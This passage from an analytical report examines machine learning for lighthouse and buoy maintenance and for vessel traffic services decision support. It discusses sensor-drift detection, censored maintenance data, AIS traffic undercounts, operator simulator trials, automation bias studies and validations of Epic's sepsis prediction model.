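| 1 | Vital | 99.8% | 53 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2 | Important | 99.0% | 11 days | 198 days |
| 3 | Necessary | 97.0% | 33 days | 65 days |

No individual aid should be below 95 per cent. If one stays below that level, the authority should consider removing, replacing or modifying it.

A Category 1 aid can have one 48-hour failure in three years and still meet its availability target, but a second lowers its availability to 99.6 per cent, which is below the target. If failures occur at random and are 2.7 years apart on average, about 30 per cent of such aids will have two or more in a given three-year period. An authority therefore needs results from many aids or many years to judge a predictor, not just whether one lighthouse met its target.

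IALA's *Disponibilidad y fiabilidad de las ayudas a la navegación* (2004) counts repair time from the failure until the aid is working normally again, and treats it as a measure of administration and resources as well as technical skill. It includes the hours before anyone notices the fault and any wait for better weather. At Milford Haven, replacing a lost buoy can take months when the weather is bad and spares are short. A single outage of 60 days cuts three-year availability to 94.5 per cent, below IALA's minimum, however reliable the lamp and battery are.

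In *Visual Aids to Navigation*, Trainor (2012), a US Coast Guard specialist, attributes lost availability to unplanned outages and to how well the Coast Guard can correct them. He calls it a myth that availability depends mainly on the reliability of components. If he is right, a tool that predicts when components will fail addresses only part of the problem.

### Seven lighthouses in south-west England

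The most detailed study of machine-learning fault detection in this field concerns the light sensor that switches a lighthouse on at dusk and off at dawn. As a sensor ages, it may react only when the sky is darker, so the light comes on late and goes off early. *Using machine learning for fault detection in lighthouse light sensors* (Kampouridis, Vastardis and Rayment, 2024) tested whether a model could detect this drift from the switching times. Engineers need a helicopter to reach some lighthouses, so an early warning would let them replace the sensor on a trip they were already making.

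Years of switching records were available, but they included hardly any confirmed sensor failures because engineers replace sensors before they fail. The models were therefore trained to recognise normal switching. The data covered seven Trinity House lighthouses, including Bishop Rock, Eddystone and Wolf Rock, from June 2017 to December 2021. Each lighthouse supplied roughly 3,500 to 4,500 records, with the time, the sun's angle, the state of the light and weather data such as rainfall and sunlight. The models had to predict whether the light was on or off from the conditions at the time.

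Of the four kinds of model the researchers tried, a small neural network ranked first, though not by a statistically significant margin. It was right about 84 to 85 per cent of the time at six lighthouses and 97 per cent at Godrevy. The researchers then simulated a failing sensor by moving each switch-on later and each switch-off earlier, by between 1 and 30 minutes, and ran the same model on the altered records. When a sensor drifts, the light's behaviour departs from the model's predictions, and the resulting drop in accuracy serves as the warning.

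Accuracy fell at all seven lighthouses, by at least 5 to 10 per cent by the time the shift reached 15 to 20 minutes. The average drop across all the shifts was 7.9 per cent at Godrevy and 44.5 per cent at Lizard. Kampouridis and colleagues conclude that machine learning can detect a drift of 10 to 15 minutes.

This result is promising but some way from a working alarm. The study does not set a threshold for sending an engineer or report how often a healthy sensor would cross it. A rough calculation suggests that these omissions matter. A lighthouse that produces 4,000 records in 55 months averages about 73 a month. If a model is right 85 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its monthly accuracy will usually fall between 77 and 93 per cent even when the sensor is healthy. A drift that cut accuracy to 78 per cent would therefore not stand out in one month. Over four months the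 normal range narrows to about 81 to 89 per cent, and the drift would show. Since sensors age slowly, four months may be soon enough.

The study also lacks a comparison with a simple rule. Around dusk in that part of England, the sun sinks roughly 2 degrees in 15 minutes, so an engineer could average the sun's angle at switch-on each month and look for a change of that size. Dark clouds would add noise to the average, so a model with weather data might do better, but this would need testing.

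Real faults may also be less uniform than the simulated ones, which shifted every switching time in a data set by the same number of minutes. The paper reports no live trial.

The Milford Haven proposal is broader and less developed. It would fit buoys with GPS to detect drifting, gyroscopes to record how they heave and spin, and sensors along the chain. A model would learn each buoy's usual behaviour and warn the port when that behaviour changed. The chain is the hardest part to inspect, because it wears most just beneath the buoy and at the seabed. A wave or collision can also break a link with a single violent jerk, and a model that follows gradual wear would have no trend to detect.

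Connected Places Catapult listed a pilot as a next step and gave no results. It also noted that ports had often abandoned earlier monitoring schemes because staff had to process the sensor data by hand and got little value from it after an incident. Better software could fix these problems if someone also maintains the sensors.

### Parts replaced before they fail

Preventive replacement benefits ships but makes maintenance records less useful as training data. Trainor reports that in 2005 the US Coast Guard set maximum maintenance intervals of 36 months for buoys and lit beacons and 60 months for unlit beacons. If crews fit a new part at every such visit, the records contain few failures and no information about how long the old parts would have lasted.

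Suppose an authority fits 100 lamps. Five fail after 18 months on average, and engineers replace the other 95 at 36 months, still working. The average life of a lamp then depends on what the analyst does with those 95:

| Treatment of the 95 working lamps | Calculation | Apparent average life |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 18 months | 18 months |
| Count each removal as a failure | (5 × 18 + 95 × 36) / 100 | 35 months |
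| Divide total running time by real failures | (5 × 18 + 95 × 36) / 5 | 702 months, or 58 years |

Using the 18-month figure would send crews out far too often. The 35-month figure mostly reproduces the authority's schedule, and a model trained on removals would learn to predict when engineers visit. The last method is the correct way to calculate a failure rate for lamps less than three years old, but 58 years is absurd as a forecast for any one lamp, because it assumes that a lamp is no more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its first. Nobody has observed a lamp beyond its third year.

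Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which records a removed lamp as "still working at 36 months". That avoids the errors in the first two rows, but it can't provide data on how lamps perform beyond the age at which they are removed. An authority could get that data by running removed parts on a test bench until they fail, or by leaving some in service longer at minor aids that have a backup light. Either would probably improve a predictor more than a better algorithm would.

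### A good reading from a bad light

Telemetry usually measures a lamp's electrical state rather than the light leaving the lens, which is what mariners need. If bird droppings or salt cover the lens, the lamp still draws its normal current and appears to be working at the monitoring centre. The proposal for Milford Haven says that lost communication makes equipment outages easy to spot, except when solar-powered lamps are obscured. In perfectly clear air, a lens that blocks three-quarters of the light halves the distance at which a ship can see it. A model trained on current and voltage could not detect this, and if its training records listed such lights as healthy, it would learn to classify them that way.

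Dirt on a solar panel is easier to detect because the battery charges less and its voltage falls. Fouling may also become more common. In their joint strategy, *2040*, the General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland expect warmer seas to increase the growth of marine organisms on equipment.

A monitor can also fail while its light still works, and IALA's *The establishment of AIS as an Aid to Navigation* (2008) warns authorities that use AIS for monitoring to allow for such failures of the AIS unit. Suppose a lamp fails once in five years and its monitor once in two, and that either failure stops the reports to the centre. Only 29 per cent of the interruptions will then be due to a failed lamp. If the authority records every interruption as a light failure, a model trained on those records will mostly learn to predict monitor failures. It might, for example, learn that storms put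 lights out when they only interrupt the radio link.

A second source of information resolves many of these cases cheaply. The centre can ask a ship's pilot to look at the light that evening, or send a drone. A draft of IALA's *Drone operation for marine aids to navigation and VTS infrastructure management* suggests flying a drone to a faulty aid before sending a maintenance crew. It also advises flying by day or in conditions the manufacturer specifies, which makes it harder to check how bright a light looks at night. Strong wind and heavy rain can ground the drone when buoys are most likely to break loose. The guideline covers only flights within the drone operator's sight, so inspecting a distant buoy still requires a boat. IALA's *Guidelines* dates the final version to December 2025.

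Position alarms have a similar weakness, even without the GNSS interference that can make a buoy seem to move. A buoy swings around its sinker, the weight that anchors it to the seabed. With 30 m of chain in 15 m of water, it can swing up to √(30² − 15²), or 26 m, from the point above the sinker. An authority that allows another 10 m for GPS error would set the alarm at 36 m. If a storm then drags the sinker 20 m down the channel, the buoy will lie up to 46 m from its charted centre on one tide and only 6 m from it on the next. The alarm will sound and clear with each turn of the tide, and staff may blame a bad GPS signal. Software that averages positions over several tides would show that the centre of the circle had moved. Detecting this shift is a good use for a model of a buoy's normal behaviour, though simple averaging may be enough.

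### Visits that a prediction cancels

The largest saving would come from sending ships only to aids that a model flags as likely to fail. But this would also end inspections of the other aids, which could show that the model was wrong about them.

Suppose an authority has 100 buoys and used to visit them all every year. A model now picks 40 to visit, and crews find faults on 10 of them. The model's precision is 25 per cent, but the authority can't calculate its sensitivity because nobody has checked the other 60. If 3 of those are also faulty, the model's sensitivity is 10 out of 13, or 77 per cent, but the records contain only the 10. When the authority retrains the model on those records, the 3 missed buoys count as healthy.

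Irish Lights' inspection results show how much a fault rate can depend on which aids inspectors visit. The share of local aids in Northern Ireland that met the required standard rose from about 70 per cent in 2023/24 to 95 per cent a year later. Irish Lights cautions that most of the lower-risk aids in Strangford Lough, which have been hard to keep up to standard, were not due for inspection that year. An algorithm that used the two percentages without accounting for this would register a sharp improvement and recommend fewer visits.

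Inspectors also find unauthorised aids by chance. Irish Lights has identified 14 aids in Northern Irish waters that were installed without its consent and so were missing from charts. Staff generally come across such aids while travelling to ones they already know about, and they don't routinely search other bays, so they would find fewer if they made fewer trips.

The practical safeguard is to schedule some visits independently of the model. In the invented example, the authority could also inspect 15 of the 60 unflagged buoys, chosen at random. It would then have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three hidden faults in the first year, and about 83 per cent over two years if the faults remained and it drew a fresh sample. An upper limit on the time between visits, such as the Coast Guard's, is also useful because the model could then bring a visit forward but never delay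 it past the limit. For the most important aids, Irish Lights' practice of inspecting every one each year is hard to improve on.

### Ship days and spare buoys

Good measurements of how much prediction saves are hard to find. Connected Places Catapult expects "significant cost savings" but gives no figure. The draft drone guideline lists lower vessel and staff costs as possible savings, but advises each authority to do its own cost-benefit analysis. Authorities do have an incentive to use ships less, because ships are expensive to run and are the UK and Irish authorities' biggest source of carbon dioxide.

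If the invented authority's ship can service four buoys a day, visiting all 100 takes 25 days. Visiting only the 40 flagged buoys and the 15 random ones takes about 14, which saves 11 ship days a year. But the flagged buoys may be scattered along the coast, and if the ship can service only three a day as a result, the saving falls to about 7 days. If each of the three hidden faults also needs a special trip later, the saving falls to about 4. The model would still be useful, but much less so than the drop from 100 visits to 40 suggests.

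Predictions may be more useful for speeding up repairs. A warning that a chain is wearing out lets the port order a buoy, book a vessel and wait for calm weather while the old buoy is still in place. If this cuts the 60-day outage to 10 days, availability over three years rises from 94.5 to 99.1 per cent, enough for Category 2. However, a port could get much of that gain by keeping a spare buoy in its yard. A spare needs no sensors or training data, and it also helps when a ship hits a buoy without warning. Authorities should compare a learned predictor with keeping a spare as well as with doing nothing.

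### Planning from the ships that AIS records

Authorities deciding where to place navigational aids use AIS maps, which show which channels ships take and where they turn. IALA expects such data to contribute significantly to reviews of these aids. A machine learning tool could group the tracks into routes and suggest where a buoy would help or where one is no longer needed.

An AIS traffic map leaves out craft that do not transmit. International rules require AIS on larger ships, but many yachts and small fishing boats have none, and warships may switch theirs to passive, as *Helge Ingstad* did. Suppose 20 merchant ships and 60 small boats pass a headland each day, and only 6 of the boats carry AIS. The map will show merchant ships making 77 per cent of passages (20 of 26), when they actually make 25 per cent (20 of 80). A tool that ranks buoys by recorded traffic could therefore recommend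 removing an inshore buoy that dozens of small boats use every day. That would be a serious error, because the UK and Irish authorities' duties cover leisure sailors and professional navigators equally.

The same undercount can affect maintenance. Irish Lights uses traffic volume, among other criteria, to decide whether a local aid needs a visit every year or every second year. If an authority measured traffic from AIS alone, aids used mainly by small boats would get fewer inspections and their faults would last longer.

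A subtler mistake is to ignore the buoys' effect on ships' tracks. Ships go round a shoal because a buoy marks it, so the map shows no traffic there. A model could then wrongly classify the shoal as harmless and the buoy as unnecessary. Records from before the authority laid the buoy, or from when it was missing, would be a better guide to whether it is needed.

Radar, cameras and marina counts can fill in some of the missing boats, especially in summer. Asking people can help too, because a harbour master or sailing club can quickly point out when much of the local traffic is missing from the map. IALA recommends that authorities consult mariners when they decide an aid's category.

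### Marks that exist only as AIS messages

To create a virtual aid, such as the buoy that *MESHKA* passed, a station elsewhere broadcasts an AIS message containing a position, and ships with suitable equipment display a mark there. Authorities use virtual aids where they can't put a buoy, as in ice, or to mark a new wreck before a vessel can get there to lay one. Because virtual aids have no equipment at the site to wear out, they are an attractive way to save ship days.

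Marks broadcast over AIS also serve fewer people than lit buoys. Some of the simpler AIS sets carried by small craft have no display, and the minimum equipment on larger ships need only list the mark as text, as Irish Lights points out. An authority can confirm that its station is transmitting, but not how many crews can see the mark, so 99.8 per cent availability for the broadcast would not mean the same service as 99.8 per cent for a lit buoy.

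A wrong position is also harder to catch. IALA calls for strict procedures to verify each virtual aid because of the risk of error. If a ship's own GNSS position is false, its display will show the virtual mark in the wrong direction from the ship, and the crew will have no buoy or radar echo to check it against. Someone could also broadcast a false mark. The General Lighthouse Authorities suggest using new communication methods to prove that a virtual aid is genuine, and they intend to keep physical aids as a fallback when electronic systems fail.

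A synthetic aid is a real buoy or beacon whose AIS message is sent by a station elsewhere. If a working link reports the buoy's position to that station, the message can be accurate. Without one, the station keeps broadcasting the charted position even after the buoy has broken loose. IALA therefore advises against sending unmonitored messages of this kind for floating aids. The same caution should apply to a machine-learning tool that estimates a silent buoy's position or the state of its light. Maintenance staff can use the estimate to decide which buoy to visit first, but an authority that put it into the AIS message would be falsely telling ships that it had checked the buoy.

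## Trials of decision support with vessel traffic operators

A VTS operator may have only minutes to check doubtful advice from software, while a maintenance planner usually has days to check a doubtful prediction about a buoy. How operators react to advice therefore matters more. Researchers have studied this in simulators, with four operators in one trial and sixteen in another. The trials give a fair idea of what operators want from such software and how it changes their contact with ships. They can't show how often operators would accept bad advice, because they didn't include any. The closest evidence on that comes from ships' officers and airline pilots.

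### The digital assistant

On 14 July 2009 the crew of the chemical tanker *Maria M* told the Gothenburg traffic centre that they would enter its area in about half an hour. At 22:06 the operator plotted a radar track that was moving oddly. It had no AIS data, and he took it for a fishing vessel. About 30 minutes later the tanker's crew reported that they had run aground. Investigators concluded that the operator should have reacted to the information he had, even though the ship was outside his area.

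Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, use this case to explain why operators need more than a screen full of data. Their assistant, modelled on one for airport control towers, shows small windows with a symbol and a line or two of text. The simplest window only gives information, such as a report that a ship's AIS signal has stopped and an estimate of where the ship is now. The symbol shows how long the window will stay open, and pressing "Acknowledge" closes it sooner. If the situation gets worse, for example because a ship has left its route and is heading for shallow water, a later window suggests an action or offers to carry it out, such as sending the ship a message.

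None of this software existed, so the researchers used the Wizard of Oz method, as in the AUTOMON test, with a person at another computer triggering each window. The four operators came from two Swedish centres and had between 6 and 18 years of VTS experience, after an average of 5.7 years as ships' officers. Each spent about 90 minutes in the simulator. The last of five scenarios ran for 30 minutes without guidance from the researchers, and an interview followed.

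Three of the four participants had attended earlier workshops, as had three of the four in the AUTOMON trial. Praetorius and colleagues do not say whether they were the same people, so the two trials may reflect the opinions of one small group that had helped shape the designs.

### What the operators accepted and refused

The operators found the messages short and relevant. They thought suggestions would be valuable under stress or time pressure, and they let the assistant do some tasks, though some operators delegated more than others. They did not always agree with its suggestions, and they could not tell what information the suggestions were based on.

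All four operators wanted to speak to the ship themselves by radio about anything urgent. "How do you know that someone has understood?" one asked, pointing out that the wrong person on the bridge might press a button to acknowledge a message. If the assistant did send messages, the operators wanted to see whether each one had been sent, received and acknowledged.

Timing was also a problem. One operator was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor in the Danafjord when a window appeared with a reminder that nobody had looked at the waters east of Tistlarna for 20 minutes. The operator did not care, but thought such reminders could be good as well as bad. They are most useful when something else has absorbed the operator's attention, as happened at Fedje, where the zoomed-in view left out the frigate, but a busy operator is also the most likely to dismiss them. They would probably work better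 if they included a reason to look, such as an unidentified echo in the neglected area.

The windows appeared away from the ships they concerned, so operators had to stop watching the chart to read them. They wanted each message beside its ship, a history of past messages, and a way to edit messages before they were sent. One operator said of the assistant that "it delegated tasks to me", and the operators also wanted to be able to delegate tasks to it.

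### Mistakes that the hidden person did not make

The person triggering the windows followed prepared scenarios and made none of the errors that a learned detector makes, such as false alarms and misses. The trial therefore could not show whether operators would notice such errors.

Four operators are also too few to reliably reveal bad habits. If one operator in five would fall into a bad habit with the assistant, the chance that none of the four would show it is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. A 90-minute session is also too short for most habits to form.

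Researchers could adapt the method by having the hidden person make mistakes on purpose. The assistant might give no alert while a ship drags its anchor, or suggest warning the wrong vessel. But a good tool might go for weeks without a serious mistake, and three in 90 minutes would quickly make operators suspicious. The trial would therefore probably overstate how vigilant operators are on an ordinary watch.

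### Sixteen operators with chat and route suggestions

An earlier EU project, Sea Traffic Management, tested simpler functions with more people. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) reports on 16 VTS operators who worked at simulated stations in Gothenburg and at Warsash in England during four weeks in 2017 and 2018. Each operator did two 90-minute exercises, one set in the Baltic and one in the English Channel.

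In the baseline exercises, operators could contact ships only by VHF radio. In the others, they could also send text messages and suggest a route, which the ship's officers could accept or reject. The functions carried information between people and did not detect dangers or recommend anything to the operator. Operators were free to ignore them. An experienced VTS instructor logged every direct contact:

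| Who started the contact | Radio only | Radio, text and route suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 153 | 132 |
| VTS operator | 160 | 317 |
| Total | 313 | 449 |

Radio calls fell in both sea areas, but the new functions more than made up for them, and total contacts rose by 43 per cent. Aylward writes that operators started about 50 per cent more contacts, but on these counts the number nearly doubled. (The extra contacts make up about half of the 317, which may explain the discrepancy.)

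The counts don't show whether this made the operators' work harder, because a text message may take more or less effort than a call. Aylward infers that workload might change, and argues that on a real watch operators could exchange routes with ships hours ahead to spread out the work. That is plausible, but some of the increase may have come from people trying out new functions. The totals don't show whether all 16 operators used these functions or only a few enthusiasts did.

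According to a summary by Praetorius and colleagues, a paper on the same trials found that the functions made operators more proactive and helped most in lighter traffic, but gave less support when time was critical. This is a serious limitation because operators need help least when traffic is light and they have plenty of time.

### Voices, habits and local knowledge

When a text message replaces a radio call, the warning reaches only the ship it is addressed to, whereas any ship listening on the channel could have heard the call. Operators also lose the spoken reply, and those in the assistant trial relied heavily on voices to judge whether a bridge team had understood and what state it was in.

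The operators relied just as much on knowing what ships normally do in their own waters. Two of the four did not normally work in the simulated area. Operators said that unfamiliar waters made it harder to tell normal from odd traffic, so even ten years at one centre evidently do not fully prepare an operator for another.

A learned detector could supply part of this knowledge, because past tracks show how ships usually behave. It would probably help most where the operator is new to the area. But tracks do not record the reasons for that behaviour, such as a berth being closed this week or a ferry master liking to cut a corner. Speech recognition can transcribe a radio call but may miss the hesitation that made the operator uneasy.

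Software can also monitor the traffic in the operators' place, and this may matter most in the long run. Operators come to understand the traffic partly by searching through it and arranging it for themselves. In the AUTOMON trial, they feared that automatic alarms would make a proactive service reactive, with operators waiting for the software to find something. They would then have to deal with each situation without already understanding it.

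### When the information or advice is wrong

As of October 2026, there is no known study in which VTS operators received deliberately wrong advice, so there are no detection or override rates to quote for them. Evidence from ships is also thin. CORDIS lists a planned project in which ships' officers will supervise an automated passage that includes a deliberately flawed decision, and such evidence is described there as scarce.

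The closest result with professional seafarers comes from *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), in which 60 officers and cadets each kept watch in a simulator at Newcastle University while an autopilot steered. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift, and the ship turned slowly to port at one degree a minute. The main display still showed the intended heading of 270 degrees. Participants could have noticed the fault by checking that display against a second gyrocompass, which was working properly, or the electronic chart, which showed the ship going off course.

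Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault. Nine did so before an alarm sounded to show that the ship had strayed too far from its track, and only nine of the other 51 did so afterwards. The researchers had been sounding other alarms every five minutes to imitate a real bridge, which may have made this one easier to ignore.

Participants who had just watched a five-minute video about complacency and automation bias did better than those who had watched one about the equipment. This is encouraging, but the warning was still fresh in their minds, so the result is little evidence of the effect months later. A VTS operator also has a different job from an officer alone on a quiet bridge with paperwork to complete, so the 30 per cent detection rate should not be applied to traffic centres, though operators there could just as easily fail to compare two displays.

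*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) examined trust in an AI assistant among 66 seafarers and nautical students. The participants saw still images of close encounters, first without the assistant's advice and then with it. Most disagreed that the advice had changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence of independent judgment, because the advice was always correct and the participants' own answers mostly were too, so they had little reason to change them. They trusted the assistant cautiously, and worried about false GPS positions and about junior officers no longer learning to judge traffic for themselves.

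People can also trust a tool while expecting it to cause over-reliance. In another part of the Sea Traffic Management project, 24 officers could see the next stretch of other ships' planned routes. Seventeen considered the information trustworthy most or all of the time, yet 14 saw a high or extremely high risk that navigators would rely on it too much. With the routes displayed, the officers acted earlier and passed other ships at an average of 1.1 nautical miles instead of 0.9. They also broke the collision regulations 11 times, compared with twice without the routes. The project's navigation expert did not think this had reduced safety, but it would make traffic harder for a VTS operator to interpret, because the operator expects ships to follow the regulations and may not know what two ships' officers have inferred from each other's plans.

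A small aviation study, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), comes closer to testing bad advice. Pilots used software to help them choose an airport, but in one scenario the software did not account for heavy traffic at Hanover. Pilots who received a recommendation were six times as likely as those without AI support to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. This estimate is very uncertain, as its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 and so just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Hospital researchers have measured the effects of wrong advice more directly.

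The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. All of these differ between a cockpit, a hospital ward and a vessel traffic centre, so authorities that want a rate of automation bias for their own operators will have to measure it.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

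The usual remedy is for the software to show the reasons for its output, which the operators also asked for. An operator who can see why an alarm sounded may notice when the reason is bad. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, argues that people who understand how a system reaches its decisions are better at judging when to trust it. Aylward cites research by van de Merwe and colleagues in which making automation more transparent improved people's performance and situational awareness.

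Results from ship tasks are less encouraging. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, gave people a simple simulated collision-avoidance task and an aid that was usually right. Following the aid led to wider passing distances. On some trials, the screen also showed a confidence value that reflected the trial's actual difficulty. Showing this value did not make people follow the aid more often overall or make their manoeuvres safer.

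Average compliance might not show whether the confidence display helped. A useful display should lead people to follow the aid more when its confidence is high and less when it is low, and the two changes could cancel out. But if people had been making that distinction well, their manoeuvres should have become safer. The task was much simpler than a VTS watch, so the experiment is a reason to test confidence displays with operators before relying on them.

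A clear explanation can also be wrong if it relies on false position data. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system that explains its recommended manoeuvre by contrasting it with an alternative. Four experienced mariners gave feedback on it in simulations that assumed perfect knowledge of other ships' positions. Under GNSS interference, the system could produce a convincing explanation for avoiding a ship that is somewhere else. Telling a VTS operator that AIS and radar disagree would help more than explaining the model's reasoning.

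A decision aid's fixed assumptions are sometimes the most useful thing to explain about it. Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, tested a commercial aid called AIM with 19 Swedish navigators. AIM suggests changes of course or speed and, like the CPA formula, assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed. The manufacturer did not disclose the algorithms, but an officer who knows this assumption can predict where the advice will be poor. The navigators treated AIM as an adviser, and some called it a "thought checker".

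That description suggests a different remedy, in which the software helps people reason instead of giving them an answer. *Beyond Recommendations* suggests that pilots who reasoned forward from the situation were better able to think beyond the system's limits. The LEAS developers had made a similar choice when they dropped recommended manoeuvres. The drawback is that operators most want a ready-made suggestion when they are tired, such as at four in the morning.

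### The designers' case

The best argument for an assistant is that operators sometimes miss information already on their screens. The operator in the *Maria M* case had plotted the ship, and the operator at Fedje had logged the frigate's call. A prompt such as "ship reported at 02:38, no track yet" might have helped at Fedje. It would need only a timer, not a learned model that could produce errors about the traffic.

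Designers also expect an assistant to reduce workload. Operators in the Swedish trial thought one would help when they were busy, but they were judging a system that did not exist. The Sea Traffic Management counts show that new functions can give operators more to do.

An invented example shows when an assistant would help. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10 of every 100 dangerous situations, while an assistant misses 5. The operator acts on every correct alert. The result then depends on how closely the operator still watches for dangers that the assistant misses:

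| Operator's own watch | Dangers missed per 100, all inputs working | Dangers missed per 100, AIS lost |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 10 |
| Assistant, operator still notices 90% of what it misses | 0.5 | 4 |
| Assistant, operator notices only 30% of what it misses | 3.5 | 28 |

The last column assumes that the assistant misses 40 dangers without AIS and, generously, that the operator keeps watch as well as before. While AIS works, even a complacent operator does better with the assistant than without it. An authority could therefore run the system for years, see fewer missed dangers, and reasonably conclude that over-reliance is not a problem. But when AIS fails, the same operator misses nearly three times as many dangers as one who never had an assistant.

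## Hospital studies: missed cases, wrong advice and loss of skill

The last example used invented figures for how many of an assistant's misses a VTS operator would catch. Hospitals offer the nearest real measurements. Doctors and nurses have worked with machine-learning alarms for years, and a later diagnosis or test result usually shows whether an alarm was right. Researchers can also give doctors wrong advice about old cases with known answers, without putting patients at risk.

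Hospital staff, like VTS operators, look for a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. But hospital staff usually have hours to act and see dangerous cases far more often, and a radiologist reading an image has no equivalent of radioing the vessel. These differences matter more for some of the studies than for others.

### A sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a machine-learning model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis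 Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the alarm threshold the hospital had chosen:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Precision | 12% |
| Share of hospitalised patients flagged | 18% |
| AUC found at Michigan | 0.63 |
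| AUC in Epic's own documents | 0.76 to 0.83 |

At those rates, the model flagged about 840 stays with sepsis and missed about 1,710, while raising roughly 6,100 false alarms.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap in AUC on how Epic had defined a case of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly learns to detect that a doctor has already recognised the illness. The Michigan team excluded scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened.

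Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The threshold argument is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more. The threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, which averages over all thresholds. Tuning might have narrowed that gap, but we can't tell from the Michigan results by how much.

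Developers could easily repeat the mistake over onset in vessel traffic services. If a developer labels a past transit as dangerous whenever an operator called the ship, the tool could learn to recognise the turn or loss of speed that follows a call. Alarms raised after the operator had acted would then count as successes in tests. The tester can prevent this by ending each recording at the first radio call.

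### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, so the 2021 figures don't describe its current product. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the new model's precision was 13 to 26 per cent, against 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. All four systems had first tuned the new model on local records, so the study can't show how well it would have done without tuning.

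The new model is better, but most of its alarms are still false. At Michigan it caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, up from 33 per cent in 2021, but raised false alarms on 17 per cent of patients without sepsis, the same share as before. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected patients differently. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review of 22 studies of Epic's tools found an average AUC of only 0.65 for its sepsis model. Epic pointed out that most of those studies had tested first-generation models, so the average is weak evidence about the new one.

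Performance also varied between hospitals. The threshold score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Other sepsis alerts vary even more, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites precision from 5.8 to 54 per cent in emergency departments. A traffic centre has the same reason to set its own threshold, since a score that separates safe from dangerous passages in a straight channel may not do so in an archipelago.

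The new model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria before it had one. Wong and colleagues excluded these cases, and the model caught 60 per cent of the rest. If it gave no useful warning for any of the excluded cases, it caught 42 per cent of all cases. A movement detector ashore has a similar delay, because it needs several position reports before it can judge a ship's track. The tanker *Sola TS* had left its quay only 16 minutes before it hit the frigate.

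### Precision and the time left to act

The sepsis model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so it comes closer to a VTS alarm than most medical tools do. Wong and colleagues counted how many scores above the threshold staff would have to check to find one patient who really developed sepsis within a given time:

| Sepsis follows within | High scores to check per true one, across the four systems |
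|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| The rest of the hospital stay | 4 to 8 |

Fewer high scores are followed by the predicted event when the prediction period is shorter. Doctors can still use a warning that a patient may develop sepsis at some point during the stay, for instance by putting that patient on a watchlist. A warning that a ship may be in danger at some point during its passage is much less useful to a VTS operator. Operators need to know about the next quarter of an hour, and precision is likely to be worst over such a short period.

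Counting patients instead of alerts can hide this burden. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently and without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint). Precision was 14.5 per cent when they counted each stay once, by its highest score, but about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour. A supplier who reports precision per vessel could make a VTS alarm look better in the same way.

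Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it has sounded. In the Boston data, an eight-hour mute lowered the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been right. At a traffic centre, an eight-hour mute could outlast a ship's passage. Muting only the condition the operator has checked, such as an odd course near the pilot boarding area, would be safer because a falling CPA could still sound a new alarm.

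Precision would be even lower for rarer events. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the new model had the smallest share of false alarms, it caught 60 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of other patients. If a VTS detector did equally well and 1 transit in 2,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in 134 would be true.

The operator has one advantage over a doctor, because a ship that answers the radio can clear up a doubtful alarm in about a minute, while a doctor may have to wait for a laboratory. But hospital staff have more time. Among the cases the new model caught, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system.

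### Radiologists and wrong ratings

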